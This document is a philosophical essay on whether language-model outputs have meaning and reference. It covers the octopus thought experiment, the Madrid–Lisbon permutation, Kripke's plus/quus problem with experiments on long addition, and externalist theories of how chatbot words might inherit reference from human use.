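Bender and Koller treat meaning as a relation M between the set of expressions, E, and the set of communicative intents, I. M contains pairs such as the sentence "Open the window!" and the wish that somebody open a window. They describe standing meaning as a similar relation between expressions and conventional meanings. A corpus contains only expressions, and Bender and Koller argue that a learner cannot work out from expressions alone, however many there are, how to pair them with anything else.

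In Bender and Koller's thought experiment, two English speakers on separate islands send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable, learns the statistical patterns in the messages, and eventually starts answering one islander while posing as the other. It handles small talk well, but then the islander sends instructions for building a coconut catapult and asks for suggestions. The octopus doesn't know what "rope" and "coconut" refer to, so it replies "Cool idea, great job!", which the other islander often said. When a bear chases her and she asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks, the octopus can't help.

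The story combines two claims, that the octopus has not learned meaning and that its replies will eventually reveal this. The second claim has held up poorly. When Bender and Koller prompted GPT-2 with the bear scenario in 2019, the model produced "You're not going to get away with this!", but a current chatbot can produce sensible advice about bears and a workable design for a catapult. The first claim doesn't depend on performance, so someone can still hold that a chatbot's words about coconuts have no connection to coconuts, even if its advice is excellent.

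Bender and Koller make their claim more precise by imagining a model that is trained on all the well-formed Java code on GitHub, with no record of what the programs do, and then asked to run one. Colleagues pointed out that this code includes unit tests, which state what output a piece of code should give for a particular input. Bender and Koller accept that a model could learn the meaning of Java from these tests, but only if its developers had equipped it to recognise and interpret them. Whether a model needs that equipment is an empirical question. The concession is significant because unit tests are themselves text, but it doesn't extend to "Madrid", since a corpus can contain a program's inputs and outputs but not a city.

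### Swapping Madrid and Lisbon

Bender and Koller argue from what the learner hasn't encountered. Hilary Putnam, the philosopher with the ant, had earlier developed a more general argument about human language, which implies that even a corpus of every true sentence would leave reference open. It uses a permutation, a rule that rearranges things without losing or merging any. Let π exchange two cities and leave everything else alone:

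π(Madrid) = Lisbon, π(Lisbon) = Madrid, and π(x) = x for everything else

We can now reinterpret English so that every name refers to π of its usual referent. "Madrid" then refers to Lisbon, and "Spain" still refers to Spain. Every predicate changes to match. "Is a port" becomes true of swap-ports, which are Madrid and all the ordinary ports except Lisbon. Similarly, Lisbon is the swap-capital of Spain because Madrid is Spain's actual capital.

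| Sentence | What it says after the swap | Truth value before and after |
|---|---|---|
| "Madrid is the capital of Spain" | Lisbon is the swap-capital of Spain | True |
| "Lisbon is a port" | Madrid is a swap-port | True |
| "Madrid is a port" | Lisbon is a swap-port | False |
| "Lisbon is west of Madrid" | Madrid is swap-west of Lisbon | True |

This works for any name and predicate. If a is the usual referent of the name and F is the set of things that the predicate is usually true of, then:

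π(a) ∈ {π(x) : x ∈ F} if and only if a ∈ F

The sentence is true after the swap (the left side) exactly when it was true before (the right side), because π never maps two objects to the same object. "Not", "and" and "every" can keep their ordinary meanings, and longer sentences built with them keep their truth values too.

How much the swap threatens determinate content depends on what propositions are. One can make the same adjustment in every possible world, so that "Madrid is the capital of Spain" is true in exactly the same worlds on both interpretations. If a proposition is a set of possible worlds, the output then expresses a single proposition, and only the reference of its parts is left open. Philosophers who think that a proposition contains the things it is about will disagree, because for them one interpretation gives a proposition about Madrid and the other gives one about Lisbon.

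Putnam directed his argument at human language, and the swap of referents preserves the truth value of everything people have ever said. If it showed that a chatbot's "Madrid" refers no more to Madrid than to Lisbon, the same would be true of a Spaniard's use of the word. Most philosophers conclude that something besides the truth of sentences fixes reference for people, and the swap alone doesn't rule this out for chatbots.

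The comparison with people is less effective against Bender and Koller, who point out that children, unlike models, learn words by attending to the same thing as somebody else. Toddlers pick up a new word from a person who is looking at the object with them, but not from a person who says it behind a screen. Dutch-speaking children who chose to watch German television did not learn German from it. These findings are good evidence about how children learn, but weaker evidence about what any possible learner could get from text, since no child reads trillions of words.

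The philosopher David Lewis answered Putnam differently. He held that some interpretations are better than others because they assign more natural meanings, which group together things that really are alike. Ports all have harbours, whereas swap-ports include one inland city. This counts against the swap for a model's words as much as for a person's, because how natural a grouping is doesn't depend on who is speaking. But the argument works only through predicates, because Madrid is no more natural a thing for a name to refer to than Lisbon is.

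### What relations among words can do

Some philosophers think reference matters less than these arguments assume. According to conceptual role theories, an expression's meaning is its role in thought and reasoning, which consists of what people infer from sentences containing it and what they infer those sentences from. Someone who understands "capital" will infer from "Madrid is the capital of Spain" that Madrid is in Spain and that Barcelona is not the capital of Spain. A model that reliably makes the right inferences would then use "capital" with its usual meaning, even if nothing had ever connected the model to a city.

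Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, attributes to Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill the view that language models acquire the inferential side of meaning but not reference. They point out that many meaningful terms have no discernible referent, which is plausible for "however" and perhaps for "justice". *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) goes further, claiming that all linguistic meaning comes from the corpus as a whole, so that no expression has meaning in isolation.

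If meaning is conceptual role, then neither the octopus example nor the swap example shows that outputs are meaningless. But "Madrid is the capital of Spain" is true because of facts about a particular city, and a pattern of inferences doesn't by itself pick out a city. Anyone who holds that outputs are true or false also needs an account of reference, at least for sentences like this.

Søgaard thinks relations among words go some way towards settling what a model's words mean. The distances between the vectors for "dog", "cat" and "car" form a pattern, and the vectors for "Hund", "Katze" and "Auto" form a very similar one. A program can line up the two patterns and produce an English–German dictionary without any translated text. Researchers have found similar matches between language models and models that process images. According to Søgaard, these matches would not have been possible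 if models had learned only syntax or inferential relations.

Bender and Koller draw a different conclusion from the same line of research. They say that if translation without translated examples became as accurate as the usual kind, it would follow that accurate translation doesn't require understanding. Dictionary-building alone doesn't settle which conclusion is right, because someone could apply the Madrid–Lisbon swap to both English and German, and the two languages would still align perfectly.

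Relations constrain what names refer to once the predicates have their ordinary meanings. Madrid is about 500 kilometres from Barcelona in a straight line, and Lisbon is about 1,000. If "Madrid" referred to Lisbon and the other words kept their meanings, "Madrid is about 500 kilometres from Barcelona" would be false. With enough distances and compass directions, only one way of matching names to places would fit. The full swap also reinterprets "500 kilometres from", so relations among words can't rule it out alone. Naturalness can exclude that odd reading, and the distances can then be used to distinguish the cities.

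### Images, tools and feedback

Matching the word "Madrid" to photographs of Madrid links it to something that depends on what the city looks like, which matching English to German does not do. Søgaard still calls the result "weak" referential semantics, because it connects words to a representation of the world rather than to the world itself.

Bender and Koller restricted their argument to systems that learn only to predict text. They allow that a learner could acquire meaning from additional data, such as photographs, to the extent that the data reflect what speakers intended. Many current chatbots fall outside the restriction because developers also train them on images, connect them to tools such as maps and search engines, and adjust them according to human feedback. If a chatbot sends "Madrid" to a mapping service and users complain when the directions are wrong, the city's streets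 influence how the chatbot uses the name. This connection directly answers the octopus argument. It answers the swap only if the connection itself fixes reference, because a description of it, such as "the city in this photograph", is more words that an opponent can reinterpret like the rest.

Some philosophers hold that a model's words can refer to things only if it was trained with feedback, so that a chatbot's words refer but those of a model trained only on text do not. Søgaard objects that feedback training might leave a model's weights unchanged, because the model was already doing as well as it could. Two identical networks would then differ in whether their words referred to things. He considers this absurd, but anyone who thinks reference depends partly on history already accepts similar cases involving people. Two speakers could be internally identical and still use "Madrid" for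 different towns because they grew up near different ones.

### Plus and quus

Even if reference to cities is secure, a word can stand for a rule, and finitely many examples may fit more than one. Saul Kripke raised this problem in his book on Wittgenstein, and Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, apply it to language models. Imagine someone who has never added a number as large as 57. She now has to work out 68 plus 57, and answers 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" she has always meant a different function, "quus":

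- x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57
- x quus y = 5, otherwise

Suppose every sum a speaker has ever done fits both addition and quus, a function that gives 5 for 68 and 57. If she meant quus by "plus", she ought to answer 5 when asked for 68 plus 57. Kripke's sceptic accepts that the sum of 68 and 57 is 125, but asks what fact about her past use makes it true that "plus" stood for addition.

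Interpreting "plus" as quus changes truth values, unlike the Madrid–Lisbon swap. "68 plus 57 is 125" is true if "plus" means addition and false if it means quus, so the sentence expresses different propositions under the two interpretations, on any account of what propositions are.

Barman and colleagues say that a language model's training data are the finite history. Real training data contain plenty of sums above 57, but one can always set the threshold higher, for instance at numbers with more digits than anybody has ever written out. Testing the model on new sums doesn't remove the problem, because passing the test only adds entries to a finite list.

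A trained model has dispositions that go beyond its training data. It assigns probabilities to continuations of texts it has never encountered, so there is a fact about what it would output for 68 + 57. Barman and colleagues ask how anyone knows that this is a disposition to add rather than to "quadd", but anyone can type in the sum and look. The main difficulty with using dispositions to settle what "plus" means, which Kripke also raised, is that dispositions include mistakes. If a model reliably got forty-digit sums wrong, and "plus" meant whatever function the model is disposed to compute, those wrong answers would be correct by definition.

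Barman and colleagues argue that building in a bias towards the right rule equips a model with one rule at a time and doesn't give it a general ability to learn rules. They also reject an appeal to learning in the limit, a branch of mathematics that studies learners who eventually settle on a correct rule as they receive more examples. Its guarantees apply to an endless series of examples, but every training run stops.

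Naturalness gives a better reason to favour addition over quus, because addition treats all numbers alike, whereas quus changes abruptly at 57 for no reason. If more natural meanings are better candidates, "plus" means addition for any person or chatbot whose use fits both functions. A training procedure that favours simple functions might explain why a network comes to add, but it wouldn't answer Kripke's sceptic, who wanted to know what makes adding correct.

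### Models that lose count

Barman and colleagues also ran experiments, in which models trained on addition were nearly perfect on sums of the lengths they had trained on, but their accuracy collapsed on longer ones. Six remedies from earlier research often extended the range, sometimes considerably, but none eliminated the collapse.

The researchers then gave models the rule. One version resembles the method children learn at school. To add 68 and 57, add the last digits to get 15, write 5 and carry 1, then add 6, 5 and the carried 1 to get 12, which gives 125. The models were asked to apply such a procedure to longer numbers and record every step. Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell from 90% on five-digit numbers to 39% on 35-digit numbers. Llama-3.1-70B, which has more than twice as many parameters, fell from 82% to zero. Qwen3-32B got 90 five-digit sums right but recorded the steps correctly for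 only 24 of them, so it reached the other 66 answers without correctly carrying out the rule as written.

Another experiment used 214 pairs of school word problems. In one example, Janet produces 16 eggs a day, eats 3, uses 4 for baking and sells the rest for $2 each. The model had to produce the general formula for her income, (a − b − c)d, and then apply its own formula to a problem with the same structure about ceramic blanks in a laboratory. Two models solved 91.6% and 90.2% of the second problems directly, but 86.9% and 72.0% when they had to use the formula. Qwen3-32B found the correct formula for 191 of the problems. It then got 181 of them right with ordinary quantities, but only 90 with the largest quantities.

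Kripke's argument doesn't predict such failures, although Barman and colleagues present them as what it should lead us to expect. The argument is that finite use can't justify one continuation over another. That is compatible with a learner always continuing correctly, and people do learn to add from a finite number of examples. The failures also don't show that "plus" in an output means something other than addition. A child who knows the method but loses track in the middle of a 35-digit sum still means addition by "plus", which is why we call her answer wrong.

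The experiments are better evidence about how particular networks calculate. They used open models from 2024 and 2025, much less capable than the best current ones, and Barman and colleagues acknowledge that tools might extend the range. A chatbot that passes the sum to a calculator avoids the collapse, but Kripke's sceptic can ask the same question about the calculator.

### Who holds "plus" to addition

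Kripke's own answer is that 125 is the right answer to "68 plus 57" because other people in the speaker's community would accept it and would correct someone who said 5. On his account, no fact about the individual speaker has to settle it. This suggests that a model's outputs could have determinate content even if the model has not grasped any rule. If a chatbot outputs "68 plus 57 is 5", users will call it a mistake by the ordinary standard for "plus".

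Barman and colleagues argue that a person faces continual correction, whereas a model taking a test is scored only against a benchmark, a fixed record of past judgements. They are right about the test, but people continue to correct chatbots after release, and developers use some of those corrections in further training.

Fenoglio (2026) argues in *Asymmetric Communication* that only people decide whether an output is correct and bear responsibility for relying on it, while the model undertakes no commitments, however capable it becomes. On this view, a wrong sum is still wrong, but the model has not violated a commitment to add. His position grants outputs the standard of correctness they need to be true or false, but denies the model the commitments that would matter for assertion and belief.

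The point that the argument applies equally to people is strongest here, because Kripke's example was about a person. Anyone who thinks he refuted determinate meaning must give it up for people as well as models. Those who accept his answer, which appeals to a community of speakers, have to explain why it doesn't cover a chatbot's words, since people read and correct them as English.

### Which leaves count as green

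Nobody has ever used "plus" to mean quus. With "green", however, ordinary speakers really do apply the word in different ways, as Travis's painted maple illustrates. Suppose a corpus contains ten thousand sentences in which people call leaves green, almost all of them about unpainted leaves. At least two rules fit these uses:

- Surface rule: leaves are green if they look green on the outside.
- Natural rule: leaves are green if they would look green without any paint or dye.

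A user then tells a chatbot that she has painted her russet maple green and asks it to fill in the "leaf colour" box on a form. The chatbot outputs "green". This answer is true by the surface rule and false by the natural rule, and past uses of the word don't determine which rule applies.

The training data might determine which rule governs "green" if it included what earlier speakers needed the word for. But a transcript of a phone call may contain only "Yes, the leaves are green" and omit that the caller was a botanist who wanted to study their chemistry, which someone in the room would probably have known. Naturalness doesn't help here, because neither rule is gerrymandered.

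Nobody seems to have published this argument about training data in exactly this form. Travis writes about people's use of words, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye conclude that a model's "tall" is indeterminate because the model lacks intentions, not because its corpus leaves something out. Two other works come close. In *The Meaning of Context and Co-text for Human Understanding*, Durt distinguishes broad context, which includes the world people live in, from "co-text", the numerical relations between one piece of text and others. Models compute with co-text, while people also use the wider context to interpret words. In *Why machines do not understand*, a reply to earlier work by Søgaard, Landgrebe and Smith (2023) similarly contrast language as people use it with the inert sequences of symbols on hard drives and in library books. The argument could combine Travis's premise that purposes settle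 what counts as green with Durt's premise that models work with text from which much of the surrounding situation is missing.

Nefdt (2023), in *Are machines radically contextualist?*, proposes that meaning in neural networks is best understood as radically contextualist. The proposal concerns metasemantics, the study of what gives an expression its meaning, so it goes further than observing that English words shift with context. For a radical contextualist, a word's standing meaning never enters directly into the content of a sentence, because context always has to turn it into something more specific. If that is true of networks, it was a mistake to expect ten thousand sentences to yield one rule for "green", and what matters is whether a particular conversation settles how the word applies.

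### How attention changes a word's vector

Grindrod examines how a network gets from its stored representation of a word to a representation of that word in context, and his answer is less radical than Nefdt's. His "transformer theory" is a theory of meaning derived from the design of the transformer, the type of network behind current chatbots. He assumes that these networks interpret sentences and asks what their way of doing so would imply about context.

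Each item in the vocabulary has one stored vector, the same wherever it occurs. Attention then replaces it with a new one. From every word's current vector, the network computes three others, called a query, a key and a value. To update "green" in "The painted leaves are green", it compares the query for "green" with the key for each word and turns the results into weights that add up to 1. The new vector is the weighted sum of the values. In simplified form, where q, k and v stand for queries, keys and values:

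weight of word j for word i = exp(qᵢ · kⱼ) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ · kₘ)

new vector for word i = Σⱼ (weight of word j for word i) × vⱼ

Suppose the values for "green" and "painted" are (1, 0) and (0, 1). If "green" gets a weight of 0.7, "painted" gets 0.3, and the other words contribute almost nothing, the new vector is about (0.7, 0.3). In a sentence without "painted", it would stay close to (1, 0). Real vectors have hundreds of entries or more, and the network repeats this process many times. GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, has 96 layers with 96 attention heads in each, and training determines what each head responds to.

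Grindrod considers this a form of contextualism. Context changes practically every word's vector in every sentence, and the stored vector for "green" needs no special slot for this to happen. In Recanati's terms, this is modulation rather than saturation, which counts against the indexicalists, who posit hidden variables.

He denies that it is radical contextualism, because the stored vectors are the same kind of object as the output vectors and have the same number of entries. The stored vectors also carry information about meaning. In BERT, the nearest neighbours of "horse" include "dog", "cattle" and "cow". Grindrod and Grindrod (2025), in *Word Meanings in Transformer Language Models*, sorted the stored vectors of RoBERTa, a related model with a vocabulary of 50,265 items, into 200 clusters. They identified 67 clusters with a clear theme, such as countries, body parts or words for smells.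 This is evidence against meaning eliminativism, the most extreme form of contextualism, which holds that words have no stored meanings and that hearers rely on memories of past uses or general knowledge.

The theory doesn't fit minimalism either. Minimalism requires a constant meaning for the whole sentence, and a transformer has no obvious place for one. The vectors for "Birds fly" differ depending on whether the sentence stands alone or follows "London is the capital of England". Grindrod leaves open whether researchers might still find a constant sentence meaning in these vectors.

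His case against radical contextualism is the weaker half of his argument. Two lists of numbers can have the same length even if only one is specific enough to make a sentence true or false. BERT's stored vector for "rock" has "stone" and "boulder" among its neighbours, but also "pop" and "punk", so it falls somewhere between the geological and musical senses. No sentence about rocks expresses that intermediate meaning, and a radical contextualist would expect roughly this of a standing meaning. In RoBERTa, one cluster has "Green" near its centre together with "Blue", "Chocolate", "Black" and "Beer". This gives some information about what "green" means, but it doesn't settle whether leaves painted green count as green.

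Grindrod's theory suggests that the two rules for "green" were too simple to describe what a model learns. Vectors can vary continuously, so a network may have indefinitely many slightly different ways of using a word, which fits Travis's view that no list could contain them all. But the theory explains how a network comes to apply "green" as it does. It assumes that the network interprets sentences successfully, so it can't also show that training made one application of the word correct.

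### Purposes that leave a trace in text

Relations among words narrow the interpretations of "green" more than the transcript example suggests. The word occurs near "chlorophyll" in some texts and near "emulsion" and "second coat" in others, so a model can learn to apply it differently in botany and in decorating. The surrounding text often contains evidence of a purpose even if nobody states it. This reply works best for purposes that people regularly write about, and less well for the reasons behind a casual remark.

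Images do less to settle the meaning of "green" than that of "Madrid". A photograph of the painted maple shows a green surface whichever rule for using "green" the caption writer was following. Feedback is more useful, because people complain when a description fails them. If a botanist complains that a chatbot sent him to a tree with painted leaves, this provides the sort of information that the original transcript lacked, though it doesn't settle how far to generalise from his complaint.

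On Travis's account, people's past uses of "green" don't settle new cases for them either. People rely on their sense of what a description is for in the circumstances. If that is enough for people, a model could also manage without a single rule, provided it responds to the same circumstances. But a model has access only to the circumstances conveyed to it through text, images or tools.

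## Whether words in outputs inherit their reference from human use

The Madrid–Lisbon swap preserves the truth value of every sentence, but it does not take into account where the words come from. People have used "Madrid" for the Spanish city, not for Lisbon, for centuries, and a chatbot's training text records some of that use. Externalists hold that what a word refers to depends partly on its history and surroundings, not only on what is in the speaker's head. If they are right, "Madrid" in an output could refer to Madrid even if no pattern in the training text singles out that city.

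### What Luke says about Peano

Kripke and Putnam made externalism prominent in the 1970s. According to Kripke, a name begins with a "baptism", in which somebody gives it to a person or thing, and then passes from one speaker to the next. Someone today can refer to Aristotle even if most of what she believes about him is false, because a chain of earlier speakers connects her use of the name to him.

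Putnam imagined a planet, Twin Earth, that resembles Earth except that the clear liquid in its rivers is XYZ, a chemical other than H₂O. Before anyone on either planet knew chemistry, people on both had the same beliefs about the liquid they called "water". Yet the word referred to H₂O on Earth and to XYZ on Twin Earth, because those were the liquids people had been using it for.

Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen applied these ideas to chatbots in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2024). Ostertag's *Language Models and Externalism* sets out their argument and then criticises it. In Mandelkern and Linzen's main example, Luke reads an article that consists of a single sentence, "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete", and repeats it to someone else. He has heard nothing else about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, and the sentence is false, because the proof was Kurt Gödel's. But it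 is false only because "Peano" refers to Peano. If the name referred to whoever had produced the proof, the sentence would be true. So Luke refers to Peano without knowing anything true about him, because a history connects the name in the article to the man.

A language model's training text contains far more about Peano than Luke's article did. Bender and Koller treated such text as mere form, but Mandelkern and Linzen reply that its strings have histories that connect them to things in the world. They conclude only that these histories may be enough for a model's words to refer. Lederman and Mahowald's *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* describes the proposal as depending on whether models belong to our speech community. Luke clearly does. He speaks English, and he presumably means to talk about whoever the article was about. His example shows that a speaker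 can refer to someone while knowing very little about them, but it doesn't show that a name's history is enough by itself.

### Oxygen has the same history

Ostertag uses the name "naive externalism" for the view that a word's history is enough to fix its reference, without beliefs or intentions. He argues that this is false even for people. His argument relies on the claim that to explain why one thing happened rather than another, we have to cite a difference between the two cases. Paresis, for example, occurs only in people with untreated syphilis, and in only about one in ten of them. If John had untreated syphilis and José didn't, this explains why John developed paresis and José didn't. It wouldn't explain why John developed it when another untreated patient didn't.

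Naive externalists can explain why "water" refers to H₂O rather than XYZ, since people on Earth have used the word around H₂O and never around XYZ. But they can't explain why it refers to H₂O rather than oxygen. Every sample of H₂O contains oxygen, so oxygen was also present whenever anyone called something water.

Ostertag considers whether experts could settle what "water" refers to. Chemists call pure H₂O "water" and never call pure oxygen "water", so perhaps everyone else defers to them. But chemists also ask for a glass of water and accept what comes out of the tap. The rest of us would have to defer only to their scientific uses of the word, and it is hard to see how we could single those out without the beliefs and discriminating abilities that naive externalists hoped reference would not require.

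This objection leaves the answer to the Madrid–Lisbon swap mostly intact, because the history of "Madrid" rules out Lisbon as its referent roughly as the history of "water" rules out XYZ. But the objection does show that history alone doesn't settle whether "Madrid" refers to the city or to something always present with it, such as the ground under it. Something else must have settled that for people, perhaps an intention to name a city, and it did so long before chatbots existed. If "water" in the training text already refers to H₂O and not to oxygen, a model only has to pass the word on, as Luke passed on "Peano".

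Ostertag's other objection is more of a threat because it is about how speakers pass words on. Kripke required that someone who picks up a name intend to use it with the same reference as the person she got it from. Without a condition like this, a man who named his aardvark "Napoleon" would still be referring to the emperor, because he heard the name through a chain that leads back to the emperor. Hattiangadi and Schoubye similarly think that borrowing a word's reference requires an intention to defer to other speakers, and that models have no such intention. Ostertag accepts that a model's words could in principle refer if models can have such intentions, or if reference doesn't require deference, but he has doubts about both.

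### Design in place of an intention

Steffen Koch accepts that models have no intentions but argues that their words can refer without them. He first made the case in *Babbling stochastic parrots?* (2025) and defends it against criticism in *What does it take to establish reference in LLMs?* He thinks Kripke's condition is there to ensure continuity between earlier and later uses of a name. People are free to continue a practice or break with it, so when they first learn a name, continuity depends on their intending to continue the practice. After that, they only need to not intend anything different. Models have no such freedom, because developers build them to apply names and kind terms (words for kinds of thing, such as "water") as the training text does. In Koch's view, this design preserves reference as well as an intention would.

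Green, in *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning*, doubts that models use words "in just the same way" as the people who wrote the training text. Models represent words as vectors based on statistics, and people may not. Green also thinks a language model can't look at a beach ball and call it red, as a person can, and may be unable to apologise. Koch answers that his claim is about what developers built models to do, not about the mechanism. He adds that a person who couldn't apologise or give warnings could still refer to people by name. This seems right, and the point about the beach ball no longer applies to chatbots that can process images.

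A name that the user introduces is more of a problem for Koch. If a user tells a chatbot that his aardvark is called Napoleon and asks what to feed Napoleon, the reply will use the name for the aardvark, although nearly every "Napoleon" in the training text refers to the emperor or one of his relatives. Koch can say that the chatbot is now continuing the user's practice. But then the chatbot's design guarantees only that it continues some practice, and something about the particular conversation has to determine which one.

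### Speaking Swahili without understanding it

Green thinks there is an easier way to show that a model's words have their usual meaning and reference. He uses J. L. Austin's notion of a phatic act, which is uttering words as words of a certain language, in a way that is sensitive to its grammar. Green can perform one by saying "Mbwa anabweka" without knowing what it means, as long as he knows that the first word is a Swahili noun and the second a verb. The words still mean that the dog barks, so someone else can quote him and check whether he was right. Dust that happened to settle in the shape of these letters would contain no words, because grammar did not influence the pattern. Grammar does influence a model's output, so Green concludes that models perform phatic acts and that their words keep their usual meaning.

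If this works, it covers more of the language than Koch's theory does. Nobody introduced "every", "not" or "might" by pointing at something and naming it, so a theory about chains that begin with a baptism explains little about them.

Koch replies that phatic acts require intentions too. A person who coughs and happens to make the sound "go" hasn't said "go". In an example from John Searle, Italian troops in the Second World War capture an American soldier, who tries to pass himself off as German by reciting a line of German poetry he doesn't understand. According to Koch, the soldier performs a phatic act only because he intends to produce a German sentence.

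This reply fits badly with Koch's own theory. If design can replace the intention to preserve a name's reference, Green could ask why it can't also replace the intention to speak English. Unlike the cough, chatbots are designed to produce English.

Koch also gives a counterexample, in which he makes up the name "Buguhajorishka" and someone happens to have that name. He isn't referring to that person, although his grammar is faultless. Green could answer that Koch hasn't used the person's name at all, just as the dust contains no Swahili. But to explain why not, Green would have to mention that nothing connects the sound Koch made with earlier uses of the name. So grammar isn't enough for names, and Green needs a historical link much like Koch's, which he could add without giving up what he says about "every" and "not".

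### What the designers wanted

The paper *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* agrees with Koch that outputs can be true or false, but denies that chains of communication extend to them. It maintains that a model doesn't process internet posts as sentences, but only as data about which words tend to follow which, much as someone could count how often "and" occurs in books by Kant and A. J. Ayer without caring what either meant.

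On this account, an output can have a truth value because the system's designers intended it to produce true and relevant sentences, and succeeded. When a thermostat displays "The temperature is 70.3 F", the sentence is true, although the thermostat has no intentions. The paper also describes a father and son who are both called Samuel and share an email address. When their bank's computer sends a message to "Samuel", the name refers to one of them in particular, even if no employee was thinking of either. It does so because one of them once filled in a form, and because the bank and its customers share a standing purpose that the computer serves.

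Part of the evidence against Koch is ChatGPT's reply when asked how it works. The reply describes tokens and probabilities well enough, but it can't establish whether such a process preserves reference. An example from Lederman and Mahowald suggests it could. A page from a biography of Shakespeare blows into a faulty photocopier, which copies it by accident. "Shakespeare" in the copies still refers to the poet, although the machine responds only to ink and nobody wanted the copies. The comparison with counting is also incomplete, because a count of "and" produces a number, whereas a model produces new occurrences of "Peano", and does so because people wrote about Peano.

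Lederman and Mahowald raise a different worry about basing meaning on designers' intentions. Suppose one team builds a model to measure how probable sentences are, and another team builds an identical model as a chatbot. It would be odd if the same text had meaning when it came from the chatbot but not when it came from the other model. Someone who bases meaning on designers' intentions could accept this difference, since purpose also distinguishes a thermometer from an ornament that looks exactly like one. But anyone who finds it hard to accept has a reason to prefer accounts based on the history of the words.

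### How new sentences could inherit meaning

Unlike photocopies, which repeat whole sentences, most model outputs are new. Lederman and Mahowald use the name "bibliotechnism" for the view that models are "cultural technologies", like libraries and printing presses, with no beliefs or intentions of their own. They try to explain how new sentences could inherit meaning on this view.

They start with a program that copies single words at random from a collection of texts. Each copied word keeps its reference. But if the program happens to produce "Shakespeare was born in 1564", they judge that the sentence as a whole means nothing, because the words are in that order by chance. Another program takes that sentence from a text and replaces the name with one chosen at random, which might give "Plato was born in 1564". The new sentence is false but meaningful, because the program reliably preserves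 the structure of the original.

Language models do something similar on a larger scale, according to Lederman and Mahowald. A model's output will be intelligible if its training text is, and gibberish otherwise. They think this sensitivity to intelligibility is enough to bind the inherited words into meaningful sentences. But it isn't enough to give each sentence a single meaning. They count a sentence as intelligible if someone could understand it in line with the conventions of English, and "A bat is stuck in the window" is intelligible whether "bat" means the animal or the sports equipment.

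### Consumers of names and copies of words

In *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, Grindrod (2024) applies two theories of language to chatbots, one by Gareth Evans and one by Ruth Millikan. He thinks philosophers have often used the wrong kind of theory, one that explains how mental states come to be about things, when the question is about words.

Evans held that a community has a "naming practice" for each name, which is a body of information that people publicly associate with the name's bearer. Producers can recognise the bearer and add new information to the practice, while consumers only use the information already in it, as everyone alive today does with "Aristotle". Grindrod suggests that models are consumers of every name they use. This requires a model to have stored the information that people associate with a name, and chatbots show that they have when they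 answer follow-up questions and rephrase their answers. Grindrod also mentions models that can label "Barbara" as a person and "the NHS" as an organisation, but this is weaker evidence because a model could do it without any information about a particular Barbara.

Evans also required a speaker to intend to take part in a particular naming practice. Grindrod leaves this out, so something else has to determine whether "Aristotle" in an output refers to the philosopher or to the shipping magnate Aristotle Onassis (Green's example). One option Grindrod mentions is Eliot Michaelson's proposal that what comes after a word can help determine what it referred to. On that view, unlike Stone and Stojnić's, "It flapped its wings" could make "bat" in the preceding sentence stand for the animal.

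Millikan's theory requires even less of the speaker. She compares words to living things with a lineage. People keep reproducing a word because it does something useful for speakers and hearers, and what an occurrence of the word means depends on its lineage, not on what the speaker is thinking. An ant's trail in the sand belongs to no such lineage. Grindrod argues that a chatbot's words do belong to one, because training makes the model sensitive to the reasons people used a word where they did, and this helps explain why the word appears in the output. He doubts that this is true of a very simple model that predicts each word from the one before it. Lederman and Mahowald go further and allow single words to refer even when a program picks them at random.

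### States that training selects

The accounts so far attribute reference to a model's words. *The Vector Grounding Problem*, by Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière, makes the more ambitious claim that a model's internal states can themselves be about things in the world, whether or not anybody interprets them. If such a state helps cause an output, the output gets its meaning from the state.

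They set two conditions, taken from mainstream theories of how brain states represent things. The state must carry information about something, as smoke does about fire. It must also have the function of carrying that information, because evolution, learning or training favoured it for doing so. Certain neurons in the visual cortex, for example, have the function of detecting edges. Some optical illusions make them fire when there is no edge, and because they have that function, we can count the firing as an error.

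Coelho Mollo and Millière think models easily meet the condition about information. A model is connected to the world only through the people who wrote its training text, but most people are also connected to enriched uranium through other people, and they can still think and talk about it. The condition about function is harder to meet because initial training rewards a model only for predicting tokens.

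*The Vector Grounding Problem* therefore appeals mainly to the later training on human feedback, in which judges look for accuracy, among other things. Internal states that help produce accurate answers persist for that reason, so tracking the facts becomes their function. Grindrod objects that it would be odd if a relatively marginal procedure made the difference between having content and having none, since GPT-3 was already impressive without it. This objection has become less persuasive because, as Coelho Mollo and Millière note in a later post about the paper, such training has become increasingly central to what models can do.

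It is less clear what the training selects for. Judges reward answers that they believe to be true. If enough of them think Sydney is the capital of Australia, training will favour "Sydney", so one could say that the function of the relevant states is to track what judges believe. Similarly, a frog snaps at anything small and dark that moves, and philosophers have long argued about whether its brain represents flies or just small dark things. Coelho Mollo and Millière consider such worries misguided, because they treat theories of content as scientific theories that explain behaviour. That is reasonable if the aim is to explain what a model does, but less satisfying if we want to know whether an output expresses exactly one proposition. In the later post they also take seriously the possibility that the contents of a model's states are "alien" and don't correspond to human concepts at all.

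Coelho Mollo and Millière argue more tentatively that token prediction can be enough for reference in some areas. Othello-GPT is a small model trained only on records of moves in the board game Othello. Researchers found that its internal activity encodes whether each square is "mine", "yours" or "empty". When they changed a square from "yours" to "mine" inside the model, it predicted moves that would be legal on the altered board. The model apparently learned to track the board because doing so helped it predict moves. But Othello has a small board and strict rules, and Coelho Mollo and Millière expect similar results only in limited areas of ordinary text.

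Their account depends on history. They imagine an untrained network that, by coincidence, has the same weights as a trained one. It would produce the same text, but they accept that its internal states would be about nothing. Søgaard's complaint about identical networks also applies to their account, as it does to any answer to the Madrid–Lisbon swap that appeals to history.

### Marion Starlight

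A name that a model has just invented has no history of human use from which to inherit its reference. Lederman and Mahowald asked ChatGPT (running GPT-4) to choose a real historical figure, make up a new name for that person and give some facts about them. It invented the name "Marion Starlight" for someone it said was born in the 18th century, wrote a famous pamphlet against the French monarchy, became increasingly paranoid, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety, and was executed during the Thermidorian Reaction. The name plausibly refers to Robespierre, but no text in the training data uses it for him. Inheritance has even more trouble explaining reference when a model draws a new picture out of keyboard characters and names its parts, since the things it names didn't exist before.

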